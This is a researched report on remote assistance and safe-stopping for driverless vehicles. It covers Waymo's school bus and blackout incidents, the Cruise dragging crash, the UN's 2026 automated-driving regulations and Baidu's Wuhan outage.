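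Unusually long delays are a more serious concern than the median delay, and Waymo did not give a worst-case figure. An agent whose video has frozen for several seconds may answer a question about a scene that has since changed. Zoox replied that its robotaxi would not act on outdated guidance that conflicted with reality or was unsafe. This safeguard should work when the sensors detect the change, such as a pedestrian stepping into the vehicle's path.

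Waymo was also the only one of the seven with agents overseas. About half of its agents work in the Philippines and hold Philippine driver's licenses. Waymo trains them on the road rules of the places they serve and has staff in the United States handle the most complex tasks, such as responding to collisions. Markey considers a foreign license an inadequate substitute for a US one. The objection has some merit, because an agent may have to interpret a local traffic rule, but no published comparison shows whether the overseas agents make more mistakes.

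Senator Markey asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's practices, and his office announced that he was preparing legislation on latency, reporting, and the qualifications and location of staff (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

### Does the number of requests matter?

Waymo told Markey that its request rate was a trade secret and was not important for understanding how well its system performs. Its cars send some requests even when they could confidently proceed, and they resolve the vast majority before an agent replies. A simple count would therefore overstate how much the cars depend on people. Waymo also said that requests per mile had fallen over time.

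This is a fair objection to counting every request, but Waymo could publish the number that agents answered, or the number in which the answer changed what the car did. Neither can be estimated well from its other figures. In February 2026 the company had about 70 agents on duty at any time, and its cars drove about 4 million miles a week. That is 11,760 hours of agent time a week. If each request took 30 seconds and the agents never paused, they could answer 1.4 million requests a week, or one every 2.8 miles. The true rate is presumably much lower, but from these figures it could be one answer every 10 miles or one every 1,000.

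Waymo's strongest defense is its safety record. It says that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers in the same areas. Remote agents were available during those miles, so the record reflects the performance of the cars and agents together. It suggests that the combination works well on ordinary days, but it doesn't show how the cars would manage if the agents were wrong more often or took much longer to reply.

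### Austin: a wrong answer

At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, a school bus stopped in the right westbound lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas. It was picking up students, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. The street has no median, so traffic in both directions had to stop. The account below comes from NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

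An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car, this one travelling in the same direction as the Waymo, passed the bus before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and the car behind it followed. Six vehicles had passed the bus illegally, five of them with human drivers, and nobody was hurt.

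International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) reports that the Waymo was behind the bus, but according to the NTSB, it was in the oncoming lanes.

The NTSB has not explained why the agent answered "No". The agent may have seen cars streaming past the bus and concluded that it was not loading, or may have had a poor view across the street. Markey's staff asked whether the agent had a US license and whether latency was to blame. The agent was in Michigan, where Waymo's median one-way latency is about 150 ms. A delay that short would not have hidden the stop arms, which stayed out throughout, though an unusually bad connection might have.

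The incident also shows that a vehicle's ability to reject bad advice protects it better against bad routes than against false information. A car can reject a suggested path if it detects a cyclist there. In Austin, the car requested help because its system was uncertain about the fact that made it illegal to proceed, so it had little basis for overruling the answer, and the road ahead was presumably clear enough to drive on. The remote assistant who told a Waymo in San Francisco that a red light was green made the same kind of mistake.

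One remedy is for the car to accept a single "yes" but require a second agent to confirm a "no". A mistaken "yes" would have delayed the car briefly, while a mistaken "no" put children at risk. If each agent wrongly answered "no" once in 1,000 such cases and their errors were independent, both would be wrong once in a million. The real improvement would be smaller, because a blurred picture or misleading traffic could lead both agents to make the same mistake. The second opinion would also take more staff time.

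The investigation was still unfinished in September 2026, when the NTSB's page described its information as preliminary. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, so it may not appear before 2027.

### The other school bus incidents

Waymo cars had been passing stopped school buses since September 2025, and the company blamed its software for those earlier incidents. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo said it designs its cars not to obstruct buses and other priority vehicles. A new software release changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. Some cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus then calculated that they might be in its way, and drove on. Waymo linked 12 citations to this behavior. It updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between November 5 and 17, 2025,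 and formally recalled them in December.

The Austin car failed in a different way. It stopped and, as far as the NTSB's account shows, did not move until the agent answered. A fix that prevents a car from driving on by itself does not help if a person then wrongly tells it the way is clear.

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to investigate whether a recall had solved the problem. Most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Schools in Austin had recorded 19 school bus safety violations, and schools in Atlanta had recorded six.

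NHTSA has not yet determined what caused the later incidents. The January 12 case shows that an agent's mistake can cause one, but there is no public count of how many involved an agent. Some may be software errors that the update missed. Waymo says it has had no school bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*). That is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and citations depend on someone recording the violation. Koopman points out that most reports came from Austin because its buses carry enforcement cameras.

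### San Francisco: too many questions at once

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic signals went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote agent a request to confirm that they can go, then wait for the answer.

The first traffic signals failed at about noon, and the cars handled the failures well for several hours. Waymo (2026) told California's Public Utilities Commission that from about 5 p.m., confirmation requests far exceeded their usual volume and answers slowed. Some cars stood at dark intersections while waiting for answers, which added to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended service and started parking its cars or returning them to depots.

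Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that the company logged as needing outside help. In over 96 percent of these, the car eventually drove on by itself. Some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so the total overstates how often cars got stuck at dark signals.

The 1,593 stops must include repeated stops by the same cars. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, described the event as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which is nearly twice as many cars as Waymo had in the area. SFCTA also reports that people had to retrieve at least 63 cars, which is consistent with Waymo's percentage. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

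The phone line for emergency services became overloaded too. The Voice of San Francisco and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* both report that city dispatchers called it 31 times and that one staff member spent 53 minutes on hold. Police and firefighters who needed a car moved therefore could not quickly reach anyone able to help.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure. The two are connected, though, because the software controlled when a car requested help and what it did while waiting, and the company decided how many people were available to respond. Waymo acknowledged in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that it had introduced the confirmation checks during its early deployment and had to adapt them to its current scale.

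Understaffing may not be the whole explanation. Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Spread evenly over the six hours before the suspension, that would be about 20 crossings a minute. Ten agents could have kept up even if every crossing had needed a 30-second answer. So either the requests were heavily bunched, took much longer to answer or came repeatedly from the same cars, or few agents were free and certified to answer them.

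In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, law professor Smith suggests that delays can also escalate beyond what a staff shortage would cause if a company sorts and assigns requests badly. Some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others. When three cars are stuck in a line, answering the second or third doesn't help until the first has moved, so a system that treats each car separately may spend its agents' time on cars that can't go anywhere. Smith was speculating about the cause, but Waymo later told the city that it had created a triage system to decide which problems to handle first.

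### A queue with 3,000 cars

A calculation shows how quickly a fleet can overwhelm its agents. If 3,000 cars share 70 agents, close to Waymo's figures in February 2026, and each request takes an agent 30 seconds, the agents can answer 140 requests a minute. The request rates below are invented because Waymo does not publish the real ones.

| Each car sends a request every | Requests per minute | Agents needed | With 70 agents |
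|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 100 | 50 | 20 are free |
| 21.4 minutes | 140 | 70 | None are free |
| 10 minutes | 300 | 150 | The backlog starts growing by 160 a minute |

The backlog's growth would slow over time, because a waiting car sends no new requests. After 10 minutes, about 1,000 cars would be waiting. The number would level off at about 1,600, when the 1,400 cars still driving would send 140 requests a minute, as many as the agents can answer. A car would then wait 1,600/140, or about 11 minutes, for each answer.

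Even after each car went back to one request every 30 minutes of driving, the agents would need about 25 minutes to clear the backlog. Real traffic would make this worse, since stationary cars create congestion, which makes other cars ask for help.

A fleet with one agent for every 43 cars may be well staffed on one day and badly understaffed on another. On a normal day, the cars' problems are mostly unrelated, so requests arrive fairly evenly, but a blackout gives hundreds of cars the same problem at once. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo's representatives declined to give San Francisco's supervisors the company's ratio of remote operators to vehicles. The supervisors could not have learned much from the ratio without also knowing the request rate, how long an answer takes, and how many extra agents the company can call in.

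Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University who has advised NHTSA, told Insurance Journal that federal regulators should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures (*Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*). Reserve staff would help with a surge that lasts hours if they can start quickly. In the example, tripling the request rate would require 80 more trained agents within minutes.

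Waymo also chose to reduce the number of questions its cars ask. It now gets an internal alert when requests about dark traffic signals jump, and it can mark a region as having a blackout. Its product director told San Francisco's supervisors that cars there no longer need to ask about each dark signal, according to Wang (2026) in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. One decision by the company thus replaces thousands of separate answers, but a mistake would affect every car in the region. The instruction also has to reach the cars, which could be difficult after an earthquake that damages mobile networks.

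### How many machines can one person handle?

Robotics researchers were studying this limit long before robotaxis carried passengers. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed a measure called fan-out in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003). It estimates how many robots of the same kind one person can manage. Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the person then needs to get it going again:

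fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

A car that drives for 29.5 minutes and then needs 30 seconds of help has a fan-out of 30/0.5 = 60, so 3,000 such cars need 50 agents, as in the first row of the table. A car that needs 30 seconds of help every 10 minutes has a fan-out of 20. A company can raise fan-out by making its cars more capable or by helping its agents answer faster.

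The formula gives an upper limit because it assumes that the person is never idle and that no robot has to wait. It also leaves out the time an agent takes to switch between cars, unless the interaction time includes it. An agent who turns from a flooded street in one city to a parade in another has to work out where the car is, what is around it and why it has stopped. If this adds 15 seconds to each 30-second request, fan-out falls from 60 to about 40 and the 3,000 cars need 75 agents instead of 50, so a fleet with 70 agents would have a growing backlog on a normal day.

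Cummings and Paul Mitchell added these delays to the fan-out model in a 2008 study of people controlling several drones. They counted the time a drone spends waiting for the operator to reorient, waiting in the queue, and waiting for the operator to notice that it needs help. Including these waits cut the predicted number of drones per operator by up to 67 percent, and operators' loss of situation awareness was the largest cause.

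Waymo's system should avoid much of that last delay, because the car calls the agent, who doesn't have to notice anything first. But the agent starts without knowing what has just happened. Someone who had been watching East Oltorf Street for the previous minute would probably have seen the bus pull up and its arms swing out. The agent in Michigan joined after the bus had stopped and had to judge the scene from that point on. Pressure to answer quickly could make this worse. Waymo measures its agents' performance by both correctness and handling time, and a company that wants fewer mistakes may have to accept slower answers and hire more people.

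### Knowing when to ask

Fan-out also depends on the machine requesting help at the right times. A machine that requests help too often fills the queue with problems it could have solved itself, and one that requests it too rarely makes mistakes that agents have no chance to prevent.

*Robots That Ask For Help* (2023), by Allen Ren, Anushri Dixit and colleagues, describes one way to set the threshold. Their robots use a language model to choose the next step. If someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave when there are two on the table, the model lists the possible actions and scores each one. The researchers first test the model on example scenes where they know the right action, and find a score that the right action exceeds in, say, 90 percent of them. In a new scene, the robot keeps every action above that score. If only one is left, the robot takes it. Otherwise, it asks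 a person which to choose.

This method, called conformal prediction, guarantees that the right action will be among those kept about 90 percent of the time, even if the model's scores are poor. With a poor model, more actions are kept and the robot requests help more often. But the guarantee holds only if new scenes resemble the example scenes. A citywide blackout is unlikely to resemble them, so the guarantee may fail when it is most needed. The method also relies on the person answering correctly, and the agent in Austin did not.

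Newer methods let the machine learn from people when to ask for help. Haoyuan Cai, Zhenghao Peng and Bolei Zhou (2025) trained agents in simulation to predict when a human expert would step in and to request help then. The agents asked less often as their behavior approached the expert's. The researchers reported a 40 percent improvement in human effort and learning efficiency over an earlier method that asked whenever the agent was uncertain. Simulated experts don't get tired or face a queue, so the savings in a real assistance center could be quite different.

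Company data show a similar trend, though in less detail. Motional told Markey that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 percent by early 2026, after its cars got better at changing lanes and driving around objects. These are shares of all interactions, so they do not show whether the total fell. Motional also uses agent-reviewed plans as training data, so help given to one car can reduce the need for help in others.

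The best threshold also depends on how long the answer will take. Suppose a wrong move is 10,000 times as bad as blocking the road for one minute, and the agent always answers correctly. Asking is worthwhile if the chance of a wrong move exceeds the wait in minutes divided by 10,000. With a half-minute wait, a car should ask whenever that chance is above 0.005 percent. With the 11-minute wait in the queue example, it should ask only above about 0.11 percent, so many cars that would normally ask should go ahead without asking.

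These numbers are invented, and the rule is dangerous because it makes cars more likely to act alone when the agents are busiest. That may be during a disaster, when the streets are most unusual and the cars' estimates of risk are least reliable. A car that is too uncertain to proceed and can't get an answer should at least avoid waiting in the middle of an intersection. Smith argues that a car that simply pauses in an active lane, in a way a human driver would not, may not qualify as Level 4.

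## How does a vehicle stop safely when nobody takes over?

A car that can't finish its trip and gets no help must choose where to stop, and every choice carries some risk. Other traffic may hit it if it stops in a fast lane, but driving on to find a better place may mean relying on a faulty sensor. The stopped state it aims for is called the minimal risk condition. According to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022), which considers the term ambiguous, this covers both where the vehicle stops and what it does while stopped.

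### From fault to standstill

The minimal risk maneuver starts when the system finds that the trip can't or shouldn't continue. A paper that the United Kingdom sent to a UN working group in September 2026 lists the reasons, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarizes documents on vehicle rules. The reasons include collisions, faults, leaving the conditions the system was designed for, and a fallback user who doesn't take over. Another is remote termination, in which someone disables the automated driving system from a distance until further notice.

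The system then has to check which of its sensors, brakes, steering motors and computers still work, because the fault may put some stopping places out of reach. The table gives a simplified scheme.

| Condition of the car | Stops still open to it |
|---|---|
| Everything works, but the road ahead is closed | Next exit, parking place, shoulder or lane |
| It can't see to the right | In its lane, or on a left shoulder |
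| It can't see ahead | In its lane, as soon as possible |
| It can't steer | Straight ahead, by braking only |
| The automated driving system has failed completely | In its path, if a separate function can brake |

iTeh Standards' *ISO 23793-1* (2024) describes an international standard for these maneuvers. The standard's first part covers the simplest ones, braking in a straight line and stopping within the lane. The separate function in the last row is what J3016 calls a failure mitigation strategy. It belongs to the vehicle rather than to the automated driving system, so it can still work when that system fails. Cars with human drivers can have a similar function. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2021) summarizes a proposal to add a function to the UN's steering rules that stops the car when its driver is unavailable.

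Once the car has chosen a place to stop, it signals, changes lanes if it needs to, and brakes gently enough for the drivers behind to respond. The ISO standard covers the signals the car gives to people inside and outside, and includes tests in which a person takes over partway through the maneuver. After stopping, the car applies the parking brake to stay in place and turns on its hazard lights. It also calls its assistance center, or the emergency services if someone may be hurt. The standard sets procedures for driving on afterwards, since moving off too soon can undo the benefit of stopping.

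### A motorway and a city street

BSI's *Minimal risk condition*, a definition from Britain's national standards body, gives two examples. A car on a highway with a minor sensor fault may move to the hard shoulder, slow gently to a stop and switch on its hazard lights. A low-speed shuttle in a city with a damaged forward lidar may have to halt at once.

Suppose the first car is doing 110 km/h in the second lane from the shoulder. It travels 306 m during two 5-second lane changes and another 233 m while braking gently to a stop at 2 m/s². In total, it drives with its fault for about 25 seconds and 540 m. If it braked at 4 m/s² in its lane instead, it would stop in under 8 seconds and 120 m.

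Stopping on the shoulder is still better than stopping in the lane because of the traffic behind. A driver following at 110 km/h who takes 2 seconds to respond and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs 139 m to stop. In fog that hides the stopped car until it is 100 m away, that driver would hit it at about 78 km/h. Stationary cars are dangerous even in clear air. In the fatal BlueCruise crashes in San Antonio and Philadelphia, neither the Fords nor their drivers braked. Many cars with adaptive cruise control may respond no better, so when an automated car stops in a fast lane, the drivers behind have to notice it themselves, even though their own automation has made them less attentive.

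For the shuttle, stopping in the lane is safer than pulling over to the curb, which would mean moving without a clear view of the pedestrians and cyclists in front of it. At 20 km/h, it can stop in about 5 m, and a car following at 30 km/h needs only 22 m. The main drawback is that a stopped shuttle blocks traffic, which can still be serious. During the San Francisco blackout, one stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes.

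Changing one condition can reverse either choice. If the motorway car had lost its forward view completely, another 540 m would be too far to drive. If the car were instead crawling in a traffic jam, stopping in its lane would be much less dangerous, and a gap to the shoulder might never open. If the shuttle's only fault were in its rear camera, it could probably creep to the curb.

### Ranking the stopping places

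Engineers can write these choices as rules. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) does this, tying the stopping behavior to conditions in the environment and the vehicle. Rules are easy to inspect, but whoever writes them has to foresee each combination of fault, road and traffic.

Another approach is to have the car compare possible paths. In *Safe Stop Trajectory Planning for Highly Automated Vehicles* (2018), Svensson and colleagues treated a safe stop as an optimization problem with no fixed destination but a preference for stopping outside the active lanes. Solving the full problem took too long for a moving car, so they developed a planner that picks from paths calculated in advance. They demonstrated it in simulation.

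The basic comparison adds the risk of getting to a place to the risk of waiting there:

total risk = (risk per second of driving × seconds to get there) + (risk per minute stopped × minutes until someone moves the car)

To put invented numbers on the motorway example, suppose help takes 30 minutes to arrive. While the vehicle waits, the risk of a serious crash is 100 units a minute in the lane, 2 on the shoulder and zero in a parking area 3 km away. Driving on adds 0.1 units a second with a minor fault and 200 with a severe one.

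| Stopping place | Driving time | Total risk, minor fault | Total risk, severe fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the lane | 8 s | 3,001 | 4,600 |
| Shoulder | 25 s | 63 | 5,060 |
| Parking area | 100 s | 10 | 20,000 |

The car should drive to the parking area with a minor fault, stop on the shoulder with an intermediate one, and stop where it is with the severe one. Faster help matters most for a car stopped in its lane. If someone could move it after 5 minutes, its total risk with the severe fault would fall from 4,600 to 2,100, but the risk on the shoulder would hardly change.

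A company would need to know how often traffic hits cars stopped in lanes, at different speeds and times of day, and how dangerous each fault makes a few more seconds of driving. Both figures are hard to get, especially the second, because the faulty system is making the estimate. If it fails to identify the fault correctly, it can choose the wrong place to stop even when its calculation is sound.

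### San Francisco, October 2023: pulling over with a person underneath

On the evening of October 2, 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a street in downtown San Francisco. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company at the time. The Cruise car braked but ran over her, then stopped. It then started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She was seriously injured, and the Nissan's driver fled.

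Cruise told NHTSA in its recall report the following month that the car moved because its collision-detection software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. The car was designed to move out of traffic after a side impact, but in this case it should have stayed still. The engineering firm Exponent, which investigated for Cruise, found that the system was no longer tracking the woman when the car moved off.

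Both parts of the design were reasonable by themselves. Moving out of the lane after a minor bump protects the people behind the car, and human drivers often do it. But pulling over was safe only if the car was right about what it had hit and where that person or object now was. The system had just failed to determine either, and it responded only to the danger posed by the car's position in the road.

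Nobody could have intervened in time, because the car moved for only about 3.5 seconds, assuming it sped up and slowed down evenly. A remote assistant would need longer than that to look at the scene and answer. The car therefore has to decide correctly, without human help, whether to stay or move after a collision.

A rough calculation favors staying in place after the car touches something it can't identify or no longer detects. If dragging a person is assumed to be 100,000 times as bad as blocking a city lane until help arrives, the car should pull over only when the chance that someone is underneath or in its way is below 0.001 percent. After such contact, the car can't establish that the chance is that low. On a motorway at night the balance is less clear, because a car stopped in the lane may cause another crash.

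Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed their software so they would stay in place after a crash like this one. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had already suspended the company's driverless permits, partly because, it said, Cruise had misrepresented safety information. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

### What the UN rules of June 2026 require

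On June 24, 2026, the UN's vehicle forum approved two similar texts, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. Both use the term "mitigated" risk condition instead of "minimal" risk condition. "Mitigated" is more accurate because stopping a car in a motorway lane reduces some risks without making the overall risk as low as possible.

The texts specify when a vehicle must reach this condition, but not how or where it must stop, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, which summarizes proposed guidance. Under that guidance, the vehicle should be fully stopped with its parking brake on, possibly with hazard lights. Acceptable outcomes include stopping in the lane or on the shoulder, or leaving the highway and driving to the nearest parking spot. A manufacturer must therefore justify its own choice. This fits the rules' greater reliance on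 a company's safety management and documented safety case than on pass-or-fail tests, which GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* describes.

The engineering association SAE argued in *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) that a vehicle leaving its design conditions must aim for a safe and lawful stopping place whether or not it has a fallback user. A passenger's presence or a driver's license should not excuse a worse stop. But according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the experts had not fully explored how stopping would differ between vehicles with and without a fallback user, and they recommended leaving an explanation out of the guidance until the next phase of work.

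In the rules for vehicles with a fallback user, the criteria for a person being "suitably engaged" include touching the steering wheel and looking at an area relevant to driving. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council want to change these criteria, according to papers from September and October 2026 summarized by GlobalAutoRegs. They would accept a person who is in a position to operate the controls and looks at any of several relevant areas, such as the mirrors, but would also require an appropriate response to the handover. The response requirement is the most valuable, because a person can hold the wheel and face the windshield without understanding the situation.

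The United Kingdom's list of reasons for stopping already includes a failed transition to the fallback user. The same five proposers want the handover rules to specify what happens next. If the person isn't suitably engaged when the available time runs out, the car would have to end the handover, stop and promptly explain why. If the person had asked for control and then not taken it, the car could keep driving. If there was too little time for a handover, the car would have to stop instead of attempting one. UN Regulation 157 gives drivers at least 10 seconds after most takeover requests, but an obstacle may be closer than that, so this change would make the car respond when the driver doesn't have time to. None of these proposals is yet part of the rules.

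The draft global regulation also covered the situation in the Cruise crash. It would require a vehicle to remain stationary after a collision unless a "road safety agent" directed it to move. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and their suppliers, objected that this assumes such an agent will be available nearby straight away. The objection is fair for a minor crash on a remote highway, where a car might block a lane for an hour, but weaker for a collision with a person, where the rule is meant to keep the car still. A rule that treated the two differently would have to rely on the automated system to identify what the car had hit, which the Cruise system failed to do correctly in San Francisco.

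Regulators may also learn little about unsafe stops. The rules require manufacturers to report a vehicle that needs to reach a mitigated risk condition but fails to. But SAE's *ADS* (2026) notes that the rules don't require a report when a vehicle reaches that condition in an unsafe place, or comes into conflict with other road users on the way. The text doesn't define an unsafe stopping place. Crashes would still become known in other ways, but the near misses needed to estimate the risk of stopping in a lane could go unrecorded.

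As of early December 2026, neither text yet binds a manufacturer. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) and UN News both gave an expected date for the regulation's entry into force of about a month after the vote. But the formal notice from the United Nations (2026) gives the countries that are party to the underlying 1958 agreement six months from July 30, 2026 to object. The regulation can therefore take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest, and only if no more than a fifth of those countries object. A country that objects or opts out in time won't have to apply it. The regulation covers cars, buses, trucks and light four-wheeled vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The European Union's own approval rules for fully automated vehicles, the European Commission's *Commission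 Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), are already in force.

The global regulation falls under a different treaty, to which the United States is a party. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country is expected to begin its own process for adopting all or part of the text, but can decline if it explains why in writing. An American robotaxi company therefore has no duty under the regulation until NHTSA makes a rule. For now, the agency is updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on work zones and behavior after a crash, and is taking comments until July 31, 2027.

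### California's freeway restriction

On November 11, 2026, California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The restriction applies to both the company's deployment permit and its driverless testing permit, according to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). The DMV told Newsweek that the cars posed an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered active construction zones despite earlier corrections (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

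The DMV cited two incidents. On November 5, three Waymo cars entered a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another Waymo on Interstate 280 in San Francisco briefly drove onto the shoulder to try to pass highway patrol vehicles that were running a traffic break. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in a traffic break, officers with their lights on weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back from a hazard.

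Waymo said the Route 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions and called the episodes "largely isolated", a description that is hard to reconcile with the company's own record. It had already paused freeway rides in May 2026 and reported more than a dozen entries into closed work zones in a June recall, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that some of those cars had driven past signs saying the ramp was closed.

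After the DMV's decision, Waymo stopped freeway rides in every market that had them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. On November 20 it announced two recalls, one over closed freeway lanes and the other over people directing traffic by hand, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Each appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reports that the freeway recall lists eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9, none involving a collision or injury. The recall's remedy for now is to keep the cars off freeways.

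In these incidents, the cars failed to detect that they couldn't continue, before any minimal risk maneuver could begin. No published account describes a car that recognized it had to give up its trip and then stopped in the wrong place. A good method for choosing a stopping place doesn't help if the car fails to detect that it needs to stop. Before lifting the restriction, the DMV therefore wants proof that the system reliably detects and responds to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. It has given no date for a decision.

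The recall over hand signals is more relevant, because some cars stopped for a person directing traffic but didn't stay stopped. This was a failure to obey traffic control rather than a minimal risk maneuver, but it resembles the earlier school bus incidents, in which cars stopped correctly and then drove on too soon. Waymo fixed the fault with a software update before it filed the recall.

If a car detects that it has entered a closed work zone, the usual ranking of stopping places may not apply. Stopping in the lane could be fairly safe because there may be no traffic behind the car, while the shoulder may be full of workers and equipment. Keeping robotaxis off freeways avoids the choice between lane and shoulder there, along with most other high-speed stops, although the DMV imposed the restriction for a different reason. On city streets, the cars can usually stop within a few car lengths.

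## What can passengers do when a driverless vehicle goes wrong?

When a driverless car stops in traffic, the people inside can do very little. A Level 3 car has a licensed fallback driver who sits at the controls and must respond to a takeover request, but a robotaxi passenger may have no license and no controls. Tesla's two-seat robotaxi, the Cybercab, has no steering wheel or pedals, according to the company's *Cybercab Rider Guide* (2026). Waymo's cars still have them, but Waymo tells riders not to touch them, even after an unexpected stop.

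The passenger may also be a child. Waymo lets 14- to 17-year-olds ride alone around Phoenix with a parent's permission, while Tesla bars anyone under 13 from the Cybercab. Other passengers are drunk, ill or asleep, or can't see the controls. Evinced, an accessibility company, describes a blind woman's ride in a Zoox robotaxi. The only Braille in the cabin was on the emergency call button, and she triggered a call when she touched it to read it.

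Even an alert adult doesn't know much about what the car is doing. On the early 2025 rides that Smith describes in *Comparing Robotaxis*, Waymo's screens showed nearby road users and the car's planned path. The newest cars of Apollo Go, a robotaxi service run by the Chinese internet company Baidu, showed neither. A passenger in a stationary car may not be able to tell whether it is waiting for a gap in traffic, a remote assistant or a tow truck.

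### The Wuhan outage

At 8:57 p.m. on March 31, 2026, police in Wuhan, China, began getting reports of Apollo Go cars blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) reports that a traffic officer said at least 100 had stopped. Police knew of no injuries, though videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the cars.

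Riders' experiences depended a good deal on where their cars stopped. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) repeats the account of a rider whose car stopped just after turning a corner. The screen displayed a message to stay belted in and a promise that staff would arrive within 5 minutes. Nobody had come after 10 minutes, so the rider pressed the SOS button. An agent answered in less than 20 seconds, blamed a network fault and said the rider could get out. The door opened normally.

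Another passenger, Lu Guanggu, was on an elevated section of the city's Third Ring Road. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) reports that Lu's 20-minute journey took nearly two hours. Customer service did not answer, and about half an hour passed before an automated voice in the car mentioned a "network issue". Lu could open the doors but stayed inside because of the traffic. City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers* describes a video from Lu in which the car's phone system disconnects one call after another.

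Lu told City News Service that the SOS system was useless while the car was stopped in the road. According to Wang, the car left the main carriageway after the SOS system responded. Both accounts could be true if a call eventually got through.

Insurance Journal (2026) describes a similar case, that of a rider it calls Luka, who made more than a dozen calls over 30 minutes before reaching an agent. The agent told him to stay in the car. After an hour he asked the police for help, and they found a driver to move the car somewhere he could get out. Luka and Lu may be the same person, so the detailed accounts of two-hour waits may come from fewer people than they seem to.

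### What caused it, and what China did

The only official explanation is a preliminary one from the police, who cited a "system failure". Baidu had not published a cause or described its repairs by early September, according to FintecDaily.

Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the cars had more likely lost contact with Baidu's central system than suffered a fault in their driving software. 数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese commentary, presents the lost connection as the established cause and says it made the cars stop where they were, but cites no official finding. A lost connection would explain why so many cars stopped at once and why Baidu blamed the network in its own messages. It might also explain the failed calls, although calls from a hundred cars at once could have overwhelmed the staff instead.

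Smith's account makes the explanation more plausible. In early 2025, Baidu's remote staff in Wuhan used a wheel and pedals to drive cars that needed help, whereas Waymo's staff gave advice. Smith did not know what an Apollo Go car would do if its remote driver failed to respond, and thought the car might not count as Level 4 if it would be left in an unreasonably dangerous position. A car stopped on an elevated ring road with trucks passing on both sides comes close to that description.

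In April, three government agencies told cities to review their robotaxi services, and China stopped issuing new permits for Level 4 vehicles, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). Companies could not add cars, start new tests or expand to new cities. Baidu's Wuhan service stopped, but its competitors kept their existing services running.

The national review ended in late June, and some cities gradually resumed issuing permits, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). By August 3, people could again order Apollo Go cars in three Wuhan districts (凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026)). FintecDaily reported completed rides in one district and long waits for a car in another.

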